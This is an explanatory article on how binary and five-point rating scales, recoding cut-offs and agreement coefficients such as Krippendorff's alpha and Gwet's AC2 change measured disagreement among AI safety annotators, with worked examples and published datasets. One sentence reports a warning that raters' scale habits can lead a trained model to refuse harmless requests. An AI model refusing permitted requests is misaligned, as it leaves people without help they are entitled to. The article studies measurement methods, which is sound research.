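# How binary and ordinal rating scales change measured disagreement in AI safety annotation

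## Rating formats in safety annotation and what rater disagreement is

In safety annotation, people judge whether an AI system's output could do harm. Developers collect these judgements in large numbers, and raters often disagree. How much they appear to disagree depends on who they are, what they are rating, and which answers the form allows. Some forms allow two answers, safe or unsafe. Others use a graded scale, commonly five points from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

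In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight before a wedding, and the chatbot recommends a three-day fast without mentioning any medical risk. Ten people rate the reply twice, once as safe or unsafe and once from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
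| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The group splits six to four on the safe-or-unsafe form. On the graded form, only two people see no harm, four see a little, and the other four spread over the upper points. H and J both answered "unsafe", but H put the reply in the middle of the scale and J put it at the top. F called the reply unsafe and gave it a 1, while G called it safe and gave it a 2. F and G differ over how much harm makes a reply "unsafe", and neither is mistaken. This difference is visible only when their answers on both forms are compared.

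### Items, scales and labels

An item is the thing being rated, such as a comment, a conversation with a chatbot, or a prompt together with the image it produced. A binary format has two possible answers, while an ordinal format has three or more in a fixed order. Survey researchers often call an ordinal scale a Likert scale. An ordinal scale guarantees only the order of its answers, so the step from 0 to 1 need not represent the same amount of harm as the step from 3 to 4.

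Many rating forms add an "unsure" answer, including many that researchers call binary. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) let raters of chatbot conversations answer "No", "Yes" or "Unsure", and about 6% of the overall ratings were "Unsure". In *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of images made by text-to-image models, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked unsure raters whether they could not make sense of the image, lacked the cultural context, or had another reason. A rater who answers "unsure" has declined to judge the item, so the answer differs from a middle rating such as 2 out of 4, which means the rater found the item moderately harmful.

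To compare ordinal ratings with binary ones, an analyst picks a cut-off and counts every rating at or above it as unsafe. Applying a cut-off to existing ratings is called recoding, and it does not give the same result as asking a binary question. For the fasting advice, a cut-off of 1 makes eight of the ten ratings unsafe, a cut-off of 2 makes four unsafe, and a cut-off of 3 makes two unsafe. The cut-off of 2 gives the same count as the binary form, but G's rating becomes "unsafe" and F's becomes "safe", the reverse of their binary answers.

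A single study may split the same scale at more than one point. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate social media comments on a five-point toxicity scale. To model which people flag comments, they counted ratings of "Moderately toxic" or higher as toxic, but they asked everyone who answered "Slightly toxic" or higher what was wrong with the comment.

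Most uses of the data require one label per item. For binary answers, the usual method is a majority vote, which labels the fasting advice safe by six to four. Ordinal ratings can be combined in several ways. Kumar and colleagues took the median of five ratings, because a single outlier often determined the maximum. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) took the most common rating. In simulations on the same images, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) averaged five ratings and compared the average with a threshold. For the fasting advice, the median and the most common of the ten ratings are both 1, and the mean is 1.5, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag the reply if applied to the mean but not if applied to the median or the most common rating.

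A soft label avoids the choice by recording the share of raters who gave each answer. In this example, the shares are 0.6 safe and 0.4 unsafe on the binary form, or 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 across the five points.

### What the labels are for

The most direct use of safety ratings is to evaluate a model. Raters label its outputs, and the developer uses the share labeled unsafe as a measure of the model's safety. According to Rastogi and colleagues (2025), these evaluations often average three to five ratings per item into one safe-or-unsafe outcome. With so few ratings, one rater with an unusual idea of what "unsafe" means can decide the label.

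Developers also use labels to train safety classifiers, which score new content automatically. One widely used example is the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that news sites use to moderate comments. Kumar and colleagues found that when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed.

A third use is training chatbots and image generators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then adjust the main model to get high predicted ratings. Any pattern in the ratings can then become part of the training objective, even one unrelated to safety. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, warn that raters' habits in using a scale can affect the trained model in this way and lead it to refuse harmless requests.

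### Applying a policy and reporting a view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two jobs that raters can be given on the same items. In prescriptive annotation, raters encode one belief set out in the guidelines, so that a model can learn to apply it to new data. In descriptive annotation, the designers encourage subjectivity, and the dataset becomes a survey of what individuals believe. Röttger and colleagues urge dataset creators to aim openly for one or the other and to document their choice.

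In safety work, trained raters follow the prescriptive approach, applying a written safety policy. Crowd raters, recruited through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually follow the descriptive approach, reporting their own views. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example of a task that suits the prescriptive approach, since a platform wants its rules applied the same way to every post.

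What a disagreement means depends on what the raters were asked to do. If two trained raters apply the same policy and reach different answers, one of them has misread the policy or the item, or the policy does not settle the case. Two crowd raters who disagree may both be answering truthfully. Pei and Jurgens (2023) note in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* that researchers who treat high agreement as proof of good data assume that a true answer exists and that disagreements are mistakes. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually keep no record of which guideline they relied on. Two "unsafe" labels may therefore rest on different clauses of the policy and still count as agreement.

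Policy work has mostly used binary labels, probably because a policy ends in an action, such as removing a post or leaving it up. One boundary, with examples on either side, is also easier to write down than the four that separate five grades of harm.

Raters giving a personal view have no external threshold between safe and unsafe to apply, so it is natural to ask them how harmful the content seems. Researchers who collect these views also want to know about severity. Mishra and colleagues argue that safe-or-unsafe ratings are too coarse for aligning models with human preferences, and they say safety work increasingly uses ordinal scales for that reason. Rastogi and colleagues (2025) chose a five-point scale, reasoning that people find it hard to sort content reliably into safe and unsafe.

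The pairing is only customary, though, and the chatbot data of Aroyo and colleagues contain exceptions in both directions. Their crowd raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure", while their in-house experts also graded the degree of harm as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

Trained raters' binary labels are hard to compare with a crowd's ordinal ratings because the people, the task and the scale all differ. Aroyo and colleagues could compare experts and a crowd on the same scale because both groups had judged conversations as safe or unsafe. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

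Rastogi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite gap with images. On 25% of images, most experts said safe but the crowd's ratings came out as unsafe. They mention the difference between text and images as a complication but don't explain it. The rating format is another possible explanation, because their crowd answered on a scale from 0 to 4, and someone had to choose a cut-off before those ratings could be labelled "unsafe".

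### Where disagreement comes from

Aroyo and colleagues separate disagreement that reflects sincerely held beliefs from noise, which they trace to rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. They add that telling the two apart needs more work. Differences in how people use a scale are a third source of disagreement.

Rater error is the source of disagreement that researchers try hardest to remove. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters in one of their samples, including some who worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. Rastogi and colleagues (2025) mixed in five plainly harmless items, such as a photo of an Irish dog made from a prompt that asked for one, and checked whether raters marked them as harmless. They also flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in a session of about 55 items, then read that person's answers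 by hand. The hand check matters because the count alone doesn't show whether a rater was clicking through or found little harm in the images.

Some items are unclear in themselves. A generated image may be distorted, or it may show a person whose ethnicity viewers perceive differently. A short comment may depend on a conversation that the rater never sees.

Instructions also add ambiguity, even through single words. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 300 people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". Insults came up in about 60% of the answers about "toxic" but only 42–44% of those about "offensive". Ratings also depend on whose harm raters are asked to judge. On the 0–4 scale used by Rastogi and colleagues, men rated the images 0.85 on average for harm to themselves and 1.24 for harm to others, while women rated them 1.08 and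 1.33. If raters are only asked "how harmful is this?", some will probably answer for themselves and others on behalf of other people, and the result will look like a difference of opinion.

Raters also disagree because their opinions differ, and these differences partly follow their backgrounds and values. In the toxicity survey, with other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who did not. Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other racial groups did, but found no significant difference between men and women.

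Finally, two people may see the same amount of harm and still pick different points on a scale, because one keeps to the ends and the other to the middle. An agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, combines all of these sources of disagreement into one number.

### The datasets

Much of the evidence on rating formats comes from a few public datasets. The table gives the formats that raters saw, as each dataset's creators describe them. DICES, the chatbot dataset of Aroyo and colleagues, has two samples. DIVE is the image dataset of Rastogi and colleagues. Its trained-rater labels come from Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge in which people submitted harmless-looking prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. POPQUORN is the collection of Pei and Jurgens, and only its offensiveness task is relevant here.

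| Dataset | Source | Question | Answers offered | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Aroyo and colleagues | 24 questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations | No, Yes, Unsure | 990 conversations | 60–70 |
| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 16 questions on the same subjects | No, Yes, Unsure | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after filtering) |
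| DIVE, crowd raters | Rastogi and colleagues | How harmful to you? How harmful to others? | Five points from "Not at all" to "Completely" harmful, or Unsure | 1,000 prompt-image pairs | about 32 |
| DIVE, trained raters | Rastogi and colleagues | Is the pair safe under the policy guidelines? | Safe, unsafe, unsure | the same 1,000 pairs | 5 |
| Toxicity survey | Kumar and colleagues | "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" | Five points from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic" | 107,620 comments | 5 |
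| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Pei and Jurgens | How offensive is this Reddit comment? | 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive") | 1,500 comments | 8.7 on average |

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) gathered views on offensive language from 4,309 participants in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. The Measuring Hate Speech project, described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), treats hate speech as a matter of degree. It uses a faceted Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates where each item lies on a spectrum while allowing for how strict each rater is.

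Later papers do not always keep the original format. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, presents a DICES-990 conversation and asks only whether the last chatbot response is unsafe overall, for any reason. The DICES raters answered the 24 questions one by one, and Aroyo and colleagues computed each rater's overall label from those answers. The label was unsafe if the rater answered "Yes" to any question, and unsure if the rater gave at least one "Unsure" and no "Yes". A rater whose only "Yes" concerned the promotion of a brand therefore gets the same overall label as one who saw incitement to hatred. Asking 24 questions may also produce more unsafe labels than asking one summary question would. Mishra and colleagues describe the trained raters' labels in DIVE as 0 or 1, although those raters could also answer "unsure".

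These datasets also contain contested items by design. Rastogi and colleagues ranked candidate images by how evenly six earlier judgements had split, five from trained raters and one from the person who submitted the image. Images with two, three or four "unsafe" judgements out of six made up about 17% of the original collection and 53% of the final thousand. Half of the comments in the toxicity survey come from the range of Perspective scores where raters in a pilot agreed least. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, and the DICES conversations come from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot. Disagreement in all four datasets is therefore likely to be higher than in a random sample of ordinary content.

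## Why the same judgements show more or less disagreement on different scales

A rater who reads a chatbot reply forms an impression of how harmful it is, then converts that impression into one of the answers on the form. Two raters can differ at either step. Statisticians describe the second step with a threshold model, which explains much of how measured disagreement changes when the number of answers is reduced from five to two.

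### The threshold model

In the model, harm is a quantity that runs from none to extreme, and each rater has a series of thresholds along that range. A rater answers 1 or higher when the harm they perceive passes their first threshold, 2 or higher when it passes their second, and so on. A scale from 0 to K has K thresholds, so a 0-to-4 scale has four, and a binary question has one. *Joint models for the longitudinal analysis of measurement scales* (2021) treats a binary item as an ordinal item with two levels.

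This model can explain why raters F and G reversed order between the two forms in the fasting example, even if they perceived the same harm. Suppose both perceive the reply's harm as 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the ordinal form, F gives a 1 to replies between 10 and 40, while G gives a 2 to replies between 30 and 60. On the binary form, F calls a reply unsafe above 25, and G only above 50. F therefore answers "1" and "unsafe", and G answers "2" and "safe".

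People are less consistent than this, so statistical versions of the model use probabilities. Mishra and colleagues give each rater a probability of answering k or higher for each point k, and require only that this probability never falls as perceived severity rises. Their model needs one such probability for each trained rater and K for each crowd rater. *Joint models for the longitudinal analysis of measurement scales* defines a threshold as the severity at which the higher and lower answers are equally likely.

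Raters can also differ in the severity they perceive, which their answers alone don't distinguish from a difference in thresholds. If a rater perceives every item as ten units more harmful and all their thresholds also rise by ten units, their answers stay the same. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) similarly notes that a model with separate thresholds learned for each rater can no longer determine the items' true values.

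*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking facts in answers to veterinary questions, uses a statistical model to estimate each annotator's thresholds and sensitivity to harm. Annotators scored the potential harm of individual claims and reached only moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.451. Their estimated sensitivities were similar, but their thresholds differed substantially. If the model is right, some of their disagreement came from how they converted perceived harm into a score.

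On a binary question, people with different thresholds say yes at different rates. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as containing stigma, while two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Exact agreement among the three was 0.39, down from 0.62 among the experienced annotators of the previous round. Two people who label the same items at rates of 66.7% and 24.7% must disagree on at least 42% of them, even if they would rank the items in the same order from least to most stigmatising. The team discussed and resolved its disagreements and revised the guidelines, which is sensible when everyone is supposed to apply the same threshold.

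An "unsure" answer can work like an extra threshold. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, a paper on detecting faint signals, models a yes-or-no answer with one criterion. Adding "not sure" creates two criteria, one lax and one strict, and "not sure" covers the range between them. This suits an observer with little evidence, but it fits safety raters less well because their "unsure" is not a middle rating.

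### How binary and ordinal disagreement are related

Comparing the two formats requires a definition of disagreement that works on both. One such definition is the average distance between two of an item's ratings drawn at random with replacement, so the same rating can be drawn twice.

On a binary form, two ratings are either 0 or 1 apart, and the average distance is the chance that one is safe and the other unsafe. If a share p of the ratings are unsafe, the chance of drawing an unsafe rating and then a safe one is p(1 − p). The reverse order has the same chance, so binary disagreement is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split.

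On an ordinal form, the distance between two ratings equals the number of cut-offs that separate them. Ratings of 1 and 4 are three points apart, and three cut-offs, at 2, 3 and 4, would make the first safe and the second unsafe. A cut-off of 1 would make both unsafe. The expected distance is therefore the sum, over all the cut-offs, of the chance that each one separates the two ratings. If pₖ is the share of ratings at k or above, that chance is 2pₖ(1 − pₖ), by the same argument as for a binary form. For a 0-to-4 scale this gives:

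expected difference = 2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂) + 2p₃(1 − p₃) + 2p₄(1 − p₄)

A 0-to-K scale has K cut-offs, and the sum includes the binary disagreement at each one. Dividing the sum by K gives the average binary disagreement across the cut-offs. This average is the scaled ordinal disagreement, and it has the same maximum as binary disagreement, 0.5. Recoding the ratings as binary at one cut-off keeps only the disagreement at that cut-off, which may be above or below the average.

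For the fasting advice, the shares of ratings at or above 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Splitting the ratings at each of these points gives binary disagreements of 0.32, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.18, which average 0.325. An analyst who splits the scale at 2 will therefore report about 50% more disagreement than the average, while one who splits it at 4 will report just over half the average.

In *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks*, Tabri (2026) calls the same formula the Gini mean difference. Counting cut-offs also yields the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions of ratings are. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) apply the idea to prediction. One of their training methods turns a graded scale into a yes-or-no decision at each cut-off and adds up the errors.

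The arithmetic also works for two people who rate many items. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gives a short proof of this result, which he credits to Vanbelle and Albert. In his example, two pathologists sorted 118 slides of cervical tissue into five grades, from negative to invasive carcinoma. At the four possible cut-offs they agree on 92.4%, 83.9%, 84.7% and 97.5% of the slides. The mean is 89.6%, which is also their agreement on the full five grades when each disagreement is weighted by the number of grades between the two ratings. Their measured agreement is therefore lower at the two middle cut-offs than on the full scale, and higher at the two outer ones.

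If only identical answers count as agreement, the pathologists agreed on about 63% of the slides, well below their agreement at any cut-off. Merging grades can turn different answers into identical ones but never the reverse, so by this count recoded ratings always agree at least as often as the originals. A low rate of identical answers on a five-point scale is therefore weak evidence that the raters saw the items differently.

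### Three items with ten ratings each

Three hypothetical items show how much the two measures can differ. Ten people rate each item from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counts as unsafe.

| Item | Ratings | Shares at or above 1, 2, 3, 4 | Scaled ordinal disagreement | Binary disagreement (cut-off 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five 1s, five 2s | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| B | five 3s, five 4s | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
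| C | five 0s, five 4s | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the ordinal measure, A and B have the same low disagreement because the two camps are one point apart in both. C has four times as much, which is the maximum. On the binary measure, A and C both have the maximum disagreement and B has none.

The binary records of A and C are identical, each with five "safe" and five "unsafe" labels. Someone who receives only those labels can't tell whether the raters chose neighbouring grades or whether half saw no harm and half saw the most severe harm. B's record has ten "unsafe" labels, as it would if all ten people had given a 4.

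Splits like C's also occur in real data. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a joke that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day, the one day when fake news is acceptable. Three of six people rated it not offensive, three rated it offensive, and nobody chose the middle answer. Another comment condemned men who call their girlfriends by derogatory names. Three people rated it 0 and two gave it the top rating of 2, perhaps because the comment repeats the names it objects to. These raters seem to have read the text differently, so moving a threshold slightly would not make them agree.

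Recoding ratings from a 0-to-4 scale as binary labels can make measured disagreement up to four times as large as the scaled ordinal figure. Item A reaches that limit because its raters disagree only about the step at the cut-off. Recoding can also hide disagreement, and with a cut-off of 2 it can hide more among unsafe ratings than among safe ones. If ten ratings are split evenly between 2 and 4, all ten become "unsafe" and a scaled disagreement of 0.25 disappears. The most that can disappear among ten "safe" ratings is 0.125, when they are split evenly between 0 and 1, the only two points below the cut-off.

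These effects may not cancel out across a dataset. Averaged over A, B and C, binary disagreement is 0.17 with a cut-off of 1 or 3 and 0.33 with a cut-off of 2 or 4, while the scaled ordinal figure is 0.25. Cai and Zafarani (2026) found in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* that recoding raised disagreement in one published dataset, POPQUORN, and lowered it in another, Measuring Hate Speech, although they used a different measure and dropped the middle answer from the second dataset.

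The numbers also depend slightly on how the analyst draws the pairs. Pairing only different raters raises every figure in the table by a factor of 10/9. This applies to both formats, so the comparison between them stays the same.

### What each format leaves out

Binary labels don't show how far apart raters' opinions are, or any disagreement that falls entirely on one side of the cut-off. The dispute over item B may not matter to a moderator who will remove everything unsafe, since all ten raters put it well above the cut-off. But a developer deciding which of hundreds of unsafe outputs to fix first would want to know that the raters were evenly split on whether to give item B the top grade.

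Ordinal labels do not show where a rater would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The analyst chose the cut-off of 2, and any or all of the raters might have chosen a different one. In item A, all ten raters might find the content acceptable if they reserve "unsafe" for a 3 or a 4, or unacceptable if any harm is too much for them. They might also split the opposite way from the recoded labels, as F and G did.

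Item A's binary disagreement of 0.5 therefore results from its graded ratings and the chosen cut-off. Reporting it as an even split over whether the content is safe would be a mistake, because nobody asked the raters that question.

### Limits of the identity

The identity holds when graded ratings are recoded as binary, but not when raters answer a separate binary question. A rater's line between safe and unsafe may not match any of their four thresholds on the graded scale, and offering more answers may move those thresholds.

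The hearing study *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity* gives some evidence that thresholds can move in this way. Listeners rated faint tones on a six-point scale, which the researchers introduced partly to make people readier to report a tone. Splitting the scale in the middle gave an average criterion of 0.6, compared with 1.2 in the team's first experiment. A higher criterion means that a listener needs stronger evidence before reporting a tone. To match the first experiment, the researchers would have had to count only the top two ratings as "heard". Judging faint tones is very different from judging harm, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the middle of a scale marks the line people would draw in another version of a task.

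Dividing by K also gives every cut-off the same weight, although the steps of an ordinal scale need not be equal, as Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018) note in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*. Tabri treats equal weights as an added assumption, suitable when there is no good reason to weight some steps more than others. If the step from 1 to 2 counted double because it separated trivial from real harm, item A's scaled disagreement would rise to 0.2, B's would fall to 0.1, and C's would stay at 0.5. Recoding is the extreme case of unequal weighting, because it puts all the weight on one cut-off.

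The arithmetic works for any set of ratings from 0 to 4, but interpreting the result as disagreement about severity assumes that raters order items along a single dimension of harm. Mishra and colleagues state this assumption, which is standard in item response theory, a family of statistical models that includes threshold models. They add that their method could handle several dimensions one at a time if raters scored each one separately.

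A single score for the fasting advice may combine two harms, the medical danger of three days without food and the encouragement the advice gives to someone with an eating disorder. Two raters who both answer 2 may be thinking of different harms. If one rater answers 1 and another answers 3, they may agree about the medical danger and differ only over whether to count the encouragement.

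## Choosing a statistic for disagreement

Researchers usually report an agreement coefficient to show how consistent the raters were across a whole dataset, since a figure for one item doesn't show this. The coefficient's value depends on how researchers define the distance between two answers and how they estimate the agreement expected from chance. Many papers leave one or both of these choices unstated.

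### What each coefficient assumes

Percent agreement is the share of items, or of pairs of ratings, with identical answers. It is hard to interpret because it doesn't correct for chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Fourteen of their twenty answers are 0. Pairing the twenty answers at random would produce a match about 56% of the time, so their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

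Krippendorff's alpha expresses this as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the pool of ratings for all items. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when two ratings of the same item are as far apart on average as two ratings drawn from the pool, and negative when they are farther apart. For Meg and Owen it is 0.095.

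Kappa follows the same logic, but its versions differ in how they calculate chance. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers, as alpha does. Cohen's kappa, which compares two fixed raters, uses each rater's own rate of "unsafe" answers. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) criticizes this method because systematic disagreement can raise the score. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items, 30 safe and 30 unsafe. If each rater alone marks 20 of the other 40 items unsafe, Cohen's kappa is 0.20. If the same rater marks all 40 unsafe and the other marks them safe, it rises to 0.31, although they still agree on only 60 items. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases.

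| Statistic | Raters | Distance between two different answers | Basis of the chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two, or all pairs | always the same | none |
| Cohen's kappa | the same two throughout | always the same | each rater's own rates |
| Weighted kappa | the same two throughout | grows with the number of steps, or its square | each rater's own rates |
| Fleiss' kappa | the same number per item | always the same | pooled rates |
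| Krippendorff's alpha | any number, gaps allowed | nominal, ordinal or interval | pooled rates |
| Gwet's AC2 | any number, gaps allowed | set by chosen weights | pooled rates, with less chance agreement when one answer dominates |

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with several measures of the distance between two ratings. The nominal distance is 0 if the ratings are identical and 1 otherwise. The interval distance is the squared difference between the ratings, which treats all steps on the scale as equal. The ordinal distance depends on how often raters used each point on the scale. It is the square of the total obtained by adding the number of ratings between the two points to half the number at each of them. Two neighbouring points are therefore far apart if raters used them often.

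### Four items, seven values of alpha

Two raters score four chatbot replies from 0 to 4. Their scores are (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 4), so the second rater scores three replies one point higher and the last one the same.

With the nominal distance, three of the four pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is 0.75. The eight pooled scores are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Of the 28 ways to draw two of them, only three produce a match (the two 1s, the two 2s and the two 4s). The expected disagreement is therefore 25/28, or 0.893, and alpha is 1 − 0.75/0.893 = 0.16.

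With the interval distance, each one-point gap squares to 1, so the observed disagreement is still 0.75. But a random pair such as 0 and 4 now counts as 16, and the average squared difference across random pairs is 4.25. Alpha is 1 − 0.75/4.25 = 0.82.

An analyst can also recode the scores as safe or unsafe at any of the four cut-offs.

| Treatment of the same ratings | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
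|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, five points | 0.75 | 0.893 | 0.16 |
| Ordinal, five points | 2.125 | 11.57 | 0.82 |
| Interval, five points | 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.82 |
| Binary, cut-off 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Binary, cut-off 2 | 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.53 |
| Binary, cut-off 3 | 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.53 |
| Binary, cut-off 4 | 0 | 0.429 | 1 |

Alpha ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the cut-off, even though the original ratings are the same. Percent agreement is 75% at the first three cut-offs, so the difference between an alpha of 0 and 0.53 comes entirely from the chance correction. At a cut-off of 1, seven of the eight recoded answers are "unsafe". The one "safe" answer will disagree with any answer it is paired with, so random pairing would also give 75% agreement, and alpha is 0.

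Weighted kappa varies in the same way. Cohen's kappa for the five-point scores is 0.08 without weights, 0.54 if disagreements are weighted by the number of steps between the scores, and 0.81 if they are weighted by the square of that number. The kappas at the four cut-offs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and 0.54 is a weighted average of them, which illustrates the link between formats that Warrens proved.

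### Unweighted kappa on a graded scale

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) criticises researchers who use unweighted kappa for ordinal rubrics, including safety rubrics. Fleiss' kappa, which is unweighted, treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 5. According to Caban, this exaggerates disagreement when raters are one point apart and can understate it when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

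Hayes and Krippendorff describe Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa as limited to nominal data, meaning unordered categories. In their worked example, five observers read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's apparent chances from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Most disagreements were one step apart. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 with the nominal distance, which treats all disagreements as equal, and 0.76 with the ordinal distance, which takes the order of the ratings into account. The gap was smaller in Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items, where alpha was 0.743 for nominal, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval distance.

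Reporting only nominal alpha can also hide a severe disagreement. If the scores for the four replies are instead (0, 4), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the raters match on three replies, but one rater scores the remaining reply as harmless and the other scores it as completely harmful. Nominal alpha is 0.72, while interval alpha is −0.17.

Kappa depends partly on how often raters use each point, so a rubric with one-point disagreements and one with four-point disagreements could have different kappas. Caban therefore goes slightly too far in writing that the two look equally unreliable.

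Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related topics, and found five that applied an unweighted kappa to a scale with three or more ordered answers. One of these reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale. Without the ratings, a reader can't tell whether raters who disagreed were usually one point apart or several. Another 26 papers reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so these counts don't estimate how common the errors are in the field. Judging whether a statistic suits a study was also hard. When Caban and three language models coded the same papers on that question, their alpha was only 0.54.

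### Rare unsafe items

Most content in ordinary use is harmless, which lowers kappa and alpha even when raters seldom disagree. In each hypothetical dataset below, two raters judge 100 items as safe or unsafe and disagree on ten. Each rater marks five of those ten unsafe.

| | Unsafe items common | Unsafe items rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 45 | 88 |
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 2 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
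| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When unsafe items are rare, two raters will usually agree on "safe" by chance. Chance alone would produce 87% agreement in the second dataset, so 90% is a small improvement. The low kappa is informative because, of the twelve items that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters called only two unsafe. A developer who wants to find unsafe items should worry about that disagreement even when percent agreement is high.

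Kilem Gwet designed his coefficients to avoid the drop in kappa that occurs when one answer is rare. For two answers, his chance agreement has the same formula as binary disagreement, 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of "unsafe" answers. It shrinks as either answer becomes rare, whereas the chance agreement in kappa grows. His AC2 coefficient gives partial credit for close answers on a graded scale.

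AC2 can be high even when raters ignore the content. If two raters each mark a random 5% of items as unsafe, they will agree on 90.5% of items on average, with a kappa of about 0 and an AC2 of about 0.9. A high AC2 on skewed data therefore shows that raters seldom disagree, but not that they can recognise the unsafe items.

### The eight-release harm study

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) shows how far apart the two kinds of coefficient can be. It covers eight releases of models that accept text and images, tested with 726 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Trained annotators gave 82,256 ratings from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They also flagged "default refusals", in which the model simply declined to answer.

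| Model | Lowest rating (refusals included) | Default refusals | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 40% | 67% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 31% | 60% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 46% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | under 1% | 46% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 1% | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
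| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | under 1% | 62% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Agreement measured by AC2 was highest for the two Claude models, but agreement measured by alpha was lowest for those two models and GPT-5. Ford and colleagues found that most disagreements were between adjacent ratings, especially "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". They argue that this explains the difference, because AC2 counts near misses as partial agreement.

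Alpha can also give credit for near misses, so the explanation depends on the distance function, which the paper does not state. If "exact agreement" means the share of matching pairs, the nominal distance is unlikely, because nominal alpha can never exceed that share and the published alpha does for five of the eight models. The interval distance would not fit the explanation either. If nearly all of the disagreements about Claude Sonnet 4.5 were one step apart, interval alpha would be around 0.75, about twice the published value.

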